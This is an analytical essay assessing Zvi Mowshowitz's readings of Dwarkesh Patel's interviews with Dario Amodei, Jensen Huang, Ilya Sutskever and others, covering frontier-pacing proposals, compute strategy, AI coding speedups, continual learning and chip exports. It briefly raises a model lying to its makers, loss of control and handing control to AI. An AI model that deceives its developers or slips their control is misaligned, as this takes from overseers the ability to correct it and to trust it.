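Patel's questions explain much of the silence on alignment in the Amodei interview. Mowshowitz complains that Patel was "remarkably obsessed" with continual learning, an AI system's ability to keep learning on the job, and didn't seem worried about catastrophe. Patel had pressed Schulman about a pause and asked Zuckerberg what he would do if a model lied to its makers, but Mowshowitz's notes record nothing comparable for Amodei. Amodei had published a long essay on AI's dangers only weeks earlier, so he wasn't avoiding the subject. Mowshowitz's *On The Adolescence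 of Technology* (2026) called that essay "a mild positive update on Anthropic."

Patel did ask about misaligned AIs, but Amodei didn't describe the monitoring system, so the host isn't to blame for vague answers. That vagueness is better evidence for Mowshowitz's charge than the lack of discussion about alignment.

### What Amodei has proposed since

Like Mowshowitz, Transformer's *Dario Amodei's warnings don't add up* found Amodei's public positions too mild given his forecasts. It criticised him for wanting to start with transparency laws and build up to binding rules later, even though governments move slowly and he estimated that powerful AI was one or two years away.

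By June 2026 Amodei was asking for more. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reported that he wanted mandatory testing for several dangers, including loss of control and automated AI research. His June essay also bears directly on the charge of avoidance, because in it he comes close to admitting that he had been asking for what he thought politics would allow. Safety advocates, including Anthropic, had concentrated on steps such as transparency laws and export controls. "These are not enough," he wrote, "but they have felt like all that was possible."

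In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei wrote that over the previous few months he had become convinced that companies must slow the improvement of their models so that risk prevention could keep up. If his view did change that recently, strategy can't explain everything he left out in February. He wanted outside evaluators to work inside AI companies with access like an employee's, democratic governments and industry to govern the pace together, and the United States to seek coordination with China while keeping its export controls.

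Altman agreed that the frontier needed to be paced and promised to admit evaluators as well, in a reply quoted in *Pacing the frontier* (Reece, 2026). *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) reports that Musk also responded favourably. Karpf objected to letting the industry police itself and pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race it proposed to slow.

Amodei (2026) gave the details at the end of November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which outlined legislation with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, and control of the overall pace. Under the speed limit, a company would have to wait before using a new frontier model to help improve the next one. Parekh's *AI* (2026), a newsletter post on the essay, puts the proposed legal wait at 60 to 90 days. Anthropic is voluntarily starting with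 14 days, and has delayed pretraining its next model, the first big stage of training, from November to January. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI improving* (2026) reported that the 14 days could grow over time.

In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) was not impressed by the fourteen-day wait. He had compared the September proposal to slowing from 90 km/h to 50 in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, when the driver should stop. He now thought he should have written 85 instead of 50. If, for the sake of argument, there are six more generations of Claude before AI reaches a critical level, the waits add up to 84 days. At the proposed legal length they would total between 12 and 18 months, although the true delay would be shorter because researchers could keep working with older models.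 Investors don't seem to have found the plan costly either. Parekh noted that Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the news.

Mowshowitz (2026) replied in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* two days after the essay came out. He strongly agreed that states should stay free to pass tougher laws than Congress, and that obeying an AI law should not protect a company from lawsuits over harm it causes. He also accepted that the United States has enough of a lead over China to take reasonable precautions.

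Mowshowitz disputes Amodei's premise that competent developers who take moderate care can make the risks very small, which he calls the "Operational Excellence Theory of Alignment." He grants that careless developers could make things much worse, and that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems. But he says Amodei asserts the rest without arguing for it, and has to, because only this premise can justify Anthropic's strategy. Amodei calls that strategy a "Race to the Top," in which Anthropic shows that responsible practices are possible and competition for staff and customers pushes other companies to copy them. Mowshowitz replies that Anthropic is also racing to superintelligence, which encourages others to do the same, and that its idea of the top is "still woefully inadequate."

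Mowshowitz has a point about the missing argument. Amodei writes that whether developers lose control of a model depends on how carefully they train it, how well they can look inside it, and whether they will hold it back when something looks wrong. These are sensible concerns, but listing them doesn't show that anyone can address them well enough with a system much more capable than its developers.

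In *AI #197* (2026), published the next day, Mowshowitz returned to his worry that people would hand control to AI even if alignment worked. He wrote that "'Handover is not the plan' is not a plan," and added that all the known alternatives look even worse.

The charge of strategic avoidance fits Amodei less well now than it did in February. He has said publicly that AI should advance more slowly, and he has promised a specific amount of restraint from his own company. Häggström promptly called that promise "so lame I can hardly find words for it," the sort of quote Mowshowitz had said such candour would attract.

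Amodei calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable." He says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely, but he doesn't say what evidence would convince it. Zuckerberg is similarly vague about what would count as a qualitative change.

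## How far can his readings be trusted?

Mowshowitz's direct quotations are more reliable than his paraphrases. In his post on the Amodei interview, a long quoted sentence about why AI companies make profits or losses matches Patel's published transcript word for word. Most of the paraphrases around it are fair, but a few change Amodei's meaning, as with his remark about "100% of today's SWE tasks."

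A LessWrong reader caught a clearer case in the Sutskever post. Patel had asked what in a human life corresponds to pretraining, the stage when a model learns from an enormous body of text. Sutskever recalled reading about a man who had lost his emotions to brain damage. According to Patel's transcript, the man stayed articulate and did fine on tests, but he became "extremely bad at making any decisions at all," needed hours to choose his socks, and made very bad financial decisions. A few minutes later, Sutskever explained why this interested him. Reinforcement learning can use a *value function*, a running estimate of how well things are going, so the learner doesn't have to wait for the final result. Sutskever suggested that emotions do something similar for people and that evolution hard-coded them. He wasn't sure an AI could pick this up from pretraining.

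In his bullet, Mowshowitz presents the story as evidence that evolution "can be highly robust," because the man lost his emotions and "in many ways things remained fine." That is true of the test results, but it leaves out the socks and the money, which were Sutskever's reason for telling the story. The omission is stranger because Mowshowitz writes a little further on that a person who loses emotions he had relied on to resolve uncertainty is "going to have a big problem." That is nearly Sutskever's point, but the post makes it look like a correction. Mowshowitz may have understood the story but summarised it badly.

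In another paraphrase, Mowshowitz turns a vague answer into a forecast. Patel supposed that Anthropic's computing power would triple every year, reaching 10 gigawatts by 2027 or 2028 at a cost of about $100 billion a year, in a market worth $200 billion. Amodei wouldn't give exact figures but said "these numbers are too small." Mowshowitz reports that Amodei is predicting growth of more than threefold a year. Amodei may have meant that, or that the gigawatts or the dollars were too low.

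These look like slips made in haste, and they matter most to readers who want to rely on a particular sentence. The quality of Mowshowitz's judgements is a separate question. Events since February have roughly tested three of his disagreements in the Amodei post.

### Did Anthropic buy too little computing power?

Amodei told Patel he had a hunch that a "country of geniuses in a data center," his phrase for AI as capable as Nobel Prize winners, was one to three years away. Patel asked why Anthropic wasn't buying the largest data center it could get.

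Amodei answered that companies have to reserve computing power a year or two ahead. Anthropic's annualised revenue was about $10 billion at the start of 2026 and had been growing tenfold a year. At that rate, revenue would be $100 billion by the close of 2026, and a further year of such growth would bring it to $1 trillion. Anthropic could commit to spending $1 trillion a year on computing on that basis, but if revenue then came to only $800 billion, he said, nothing could save the company from bankruptcy. He was confident about the technology and much less sure how soon customers would pay for it, so Anthropic had bought enough computing power for strong growth but not for "the full 10x a year." Fortune (2026) reported the answer as a warning that even a slight miscalculation could bankrupt the company.

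Mowshowitz mostly accepted this, though he noted that a company that buys too much computing power survives if it can resell the excess for at least what it paid. He still called Anthropic's approach underinvestment, at least in hindsight, but allowed that it might have been a sensible bet. He also argued that either Amodei wasn't confident enough in his forecasts to stake the company on them, or he couldn't do so because the computing power wasn't for sale or nobody would finance it.

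Amodei also denied that caution meant holding back on research. In his toy example, a company spends $100 billion a year on computing. Half of it serves customers and brings in $150 billion, and the other half goes to training, so the company makes a profit of $50 billion. On this account, an AI company turns a profit by underestimating demand, because customers then use up computing power meant for research. If demand is lower than expected, research gets more computing power and the company may make a loss.

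Mowshowitz found this "so weird" but thought it kind of made sense. He objected that the split doesn't have to be even. Anthropic could buy twice as much, keep three-quarters of it for its own use and raise money to cover the loss. When Patel suggested an uneven split, Amodei answered, by Mowshowitz's account, that returns diminish after perhaps $50 billion a year. Mowshowitz wasn't convinced, arguing that a company that really had geniuses in its data centre should find plenty of profitable work for more of them.

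Market conditions have since tended to support Mowshowitz's view. In *Dylan Patel*, an August interview with the chip analyst, Patel (2026) described computing power as scarce, and Anthropic and OpenAI as on track to control most of the world's usable supply within a few years, because they earn more from it than others do and can outbid them. If he is right, extra capacity would probably be easy to use or resell, which was Mowshowitz's condition for surviving the purchase of too much.

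But Amodei's bankruptcy example involved computing power starting at the end of 2027, so it's too early to know whether the purchase he declined would have paid off. A strong market in August also can't show how risky the purchase looked in February, or how firmly Amodei believed his own forecasts.

### How much does AI speed up coding?

The argument over coding speed rests partly on Mowshowitz's omission of the phrase "total factor." Amodei said coding models gave "maybe, I don't know, a 15-20% total factor speed up." The phrase comes from economics, where it describes the output of a whole operation relative to all its inputs. Amodei was explaining why the lab with the best coding model doesn't pull far ahead of the others, so he was probably talking about Anthropic's overall progress. Mowshowitz calls the figure simply a speedup, and responds by citing the pace of coding and his own gain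 of more than 500%.

Both figures can be right. If AI does a fifth of a company's work six times as fast and does not speed up the rest, then by Amdahl's law the work as a whole goes 1 / (0.8 + 0.2/6) = 1.2 times as fast, a gain of 20%.

Patel had wondered whether there was any productivity gain at all. He cited an experiment in which experienced programmers felt faster with AI but were about 20% less productive, and he asked where the renaissance of software was. Amodei said the gains within Anthropic were unambiguous and showed up every few months in its model launches. He added that the company wouldn't bother keeping its tools from competitors if they were secretly slowing down its own staff. Mowshowitz agreed that refusing to let OpenAI use Claude was a costly signal. It is good evidence that Anthropic believed in the gains, but that belief could be mistaken, as it was for the programmers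 in the experiment.

The best evidence on Anthropic's overall pace comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, an independent group that evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks examining the company. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its previous pace, and tentatively attributed 80% of the acceleration to AI. That implies AI increased the pace by very roughly 80%, several times Amodei's figure.

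But Amodei was speaking in February, and METR thought other factors had counted for more in late 2025. Anthropic's own numbers, quoted by Patel (2026) in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, also suggest that the effect was small at the time of the interview. Claude led under 1% of the company's AI research and development work in February and more than 26% by August. Amodei had told Patel that the speedup was about 5% six months earlier and would keep growing. If it had kept multiplying at that pace, it would have reached between 65% and 130% by October. Two rough guesses are a weak basis for a trend, but METR's result is at least compatible with them.

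The estimate is also uncertain. According to Lorica, it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old pace depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and drops to 1.4 when models from other labs are included. Mowshowitz (2026) gives a range of about 1.3 to 3 in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement), and comments that this is "what has been obviously happening."

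Mowshowitz said in February that coding productivity was clearly accelerating, and he was right. His reason for rejecting Amodei's number was weaker. The programmers in the experiment Patel cited had misjudged their own speed, and Mowshowitz's 500% is also a self-estimate. It may be accurate for someone who uses Claude to build tools he wouldn't otherwise have, but it is weak evidence of the speedup at a company full of professional engineers.

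### Does AI need to learn on the job?

Patel has long argued that AI models are held back by their lack of continual learning. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* quotes a 2025 blog post in which he called this a "huge huge problem," and reports that Sutskever agreed. Patel told Amodei that a new employee may be of little use at first, but over several months picks up the context and becomes very valuable. He asked when an AI would be as good as a human video editor who had worked with him for six months.

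Amodei thought existing methods might be enough. Training gives a model far broader knowledge than any person has, and a model can also learn from whatever it is given to read during a task. A person would need days or weeks to read a million tokens, the pieces of text a model processes. Patel objected that programming, where AI had advanced fastest, is unusual because so much of what a worker needs to know is already written down in the code. Amodei replied that a model reading the code is learning on the job, and that a new engineer might need six months to understand the same code.

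Mowshowitz sided with Amodei and proposed writing things down in other jobs too. He bet that Claude could do most of an editor's job if someone gave it six months of the attention a new editor would get and kept copious notes on preferences and trade-offs. Patel had already argued against this approach in a blog post, saying that nobody could learn the saxophone from a long written summary of someone else's lessons. Mowshowitz also said the problem could easily be solved "via [CENSORED]." He may have a good idea, but readers can't evaluate it because he won't name the method.

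In November 2026, Patel shortened his forecast for superintelligence. Earlier in the year he would have put it at least most of a decade away. He now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, possibly within months, and the best experts in every field by 2030. AI's recent success in mathematics persuaded him. He also argues that AI research is full of problems where a computer can check whether an attempt worked, so models can get very good at it while remaining poor at other jobs, and then help build models without those weaknesses.

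This is a smaller concession to Mowshowitz than it sounds. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026), recorded eleven days later, Patel still holds that models are less productive because they lack some learning abilities. GPT-6 can solve Millennium Prize problems, he says, "but it can't be my video editor." In a sponsor's message in August, he had described using an AI bot to help him recruit a human video editor.

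So Patel now agrees that AI can advance very quickly before anyone solves continual learning, which is the part of the dispute that matters most for safety. He hasn't accepted that notes are a good substitute. His trouble with video editing is some evidence that they aren't, though he doesn't describe trying anything like the six months of coaching Mowshowitz had in mind. His forecast is also still untested. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) says many people who revised their timelines that month should have done so earlier, but he worries that some are now overreacting. He puts the chance of an AI that can fully take over AI research in 2027 at somewhat under 50%.

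### Does Jensen Huang mean what he says?

Judging whether a guest is sincere is harder than judging a forecast, and Mowshowitz tries it most often with Jensen Huang. Huang runs the chipmaker Nvidia, so the interview has little to do with aligning AI. Patel spent about an hour on the company's business and then argued with him about whether the United States should let it sell AI chips to China.

Mowshowitz accuses Huang of contradicting himself. Huang says Nvidia's chips are far better than Chinese ones, but also that China can make all the chips it needs. He says America is so far ahead that some sales to China won't matter, but also that without them America gives up the world's second-largest market. He says at one point that developers can move their models to other chips and at another that they can't. He also says that selling to China wouldn't change how much computing power it has,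 yet would decide whether its programmers stay with CUDA, Nvidia's software platform.

Some of these claims are more compatible than Mowshowitz allows. China could have enough chips to train one dangerous model and still be an enormous market for better chips. But Huang also said China has data centres "fully powered, sitting empty." If so, China is short of chips rather than power, and every chip Nvidia sells there adds to what China can do. Patel made this argument to Huang directly, and Huang never really answered it.

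Huang has a better case about the long run. Programmers tune software for the chips they have. If Chinese developers have to use Huawei's chips, their models will run best on those, and customers in the Middle East and the global south may then buy Huawei too. He would keep Nvidia's newest generation for America and sell China older chips. Mowshowitz replies that Nvidia already sells everything it can make, so a chip sent to China is a chip an American company doesn't get. That is persuasive while the shortage lasts, but Huang worries about what happens afterwards. Mowshowitz has a stronger reply for that period: China wants to make its own chips and would restrict Nvidia's sales whenever they threatened Huawei. He adds that Anthropic runs the same models on three kinds of chip. Huang had conceded this was possible but said it took a lot of work.

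Mowshowitz concludes that Huang cares only about selling chips, relying heavily on a passage in which Huang called it good news if a company's AI model runs best on American hardware, and bad news if the world's models run best on someone else's. Huang also opposed the obvious compromise of meeting Western demand first and selling China whatever is left.

On superintelligence, though, Mowshowitz thinks Huang is sincere and doesn't see it coming. There is decent evidence for this, because the mistake cost Huang money. He passed up an early investment in Anthropic partly because he hadn't grasped how much computing it would need, and the company went on to build its systems around Google's and Amazon's chips. Mowshowitz is harsher about exports, saying Huang "understands perfectly well and is pretending not to." A LessWrong reader offered a simpler explanation, that Huang thinks of winning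 purely as beating other businesses. If so, he could make all the same arguments in good faith. The reader quoted a book in which Huang tells Nvidia's head of logistics not to spend "one brain cell" planning for the loss of its main supplier in Taiwan.

Mowshowitz's reading is less well supported when he discusses how Nvidia allocates scarce chips. Huang said Nvidia fills orders first come, first served, at a fixed price, because he wants to be dependable. Mowshowitz admits he has no inside information but thinks this "smells like straight up bullshit." He argues that a company indifferent to who gets its chips would raise its prices, that a real queue would have produced a different pattern of deliveries, and that Elon Musk would surely have tried to jump the queue. Holding prices below what buyers would pay does let Nvidia do favours for some customers, but companies also do it to keep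 customers loyal, which is roughly the reason Huang gave. Delivery figures could settle the matter, but Mowshowitz gives none.

His Nvidia shares probably don't explain his conclusions. A shareholder would normally want the company to sell to more customers, and he argues against that. By his own account he gives up little, since Nvidia can sell every chip anyway.

Mowshowitz looked for people who disagreed with him. The most serious defence of Huang he could find was Ed Elson's, and he still thought it was poor. He also thought the harshest attacks, which called Huang's position completely amoral, were "about one notch too harsh."

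### What can an interview show?

Patel's questions about exports, which most hosts don't ask, drew out more of Huang's thinking than the business questions did. ChinaTalk, a newsletter about China and technology, says few of Huang's long interviews have raised chips or China. A host's interests can also crowd out other subjects, as the discussion of continual learning did in the Amodei interview.

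Guests promote their companies and withhold some information. Amodei told Patel that Anthropic's coding tools had put it ahead of its competitors, but wouldn't give figures for its computing power. A securities filing is a better source for such information, because a company can face legal penalties for misleading investors. Written plans can also be more specific than interviews. Amodei spoke only in general terms about governance and monitoring in February, but by the end of November he had published an outline for legislation.

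The advantage of an interview is that someone can ask a follow-up question. Nvidia would be unlikely to put Huang's remark about good and bad news in a policy paper, and no company document would need to include Schulman's admission that he had no good answer about what a pause would be waiting for. Companies can edit what they publish, and sometimes what others publish about them. METR had unusual access to Anthropic, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying that evidence could help other AI developers.

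Mowshowitz doesn't present his posts as a replacement for the interviews. *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (Mowshowitz, 2026) covers an interview with a researcher who had called for a pause in frontier AI progress. It includes the usual warning that some points are left out. Mowshowitz adds that what Christiano says matters more than his own commentary, and suggests that readers consider going through the whole conversation.
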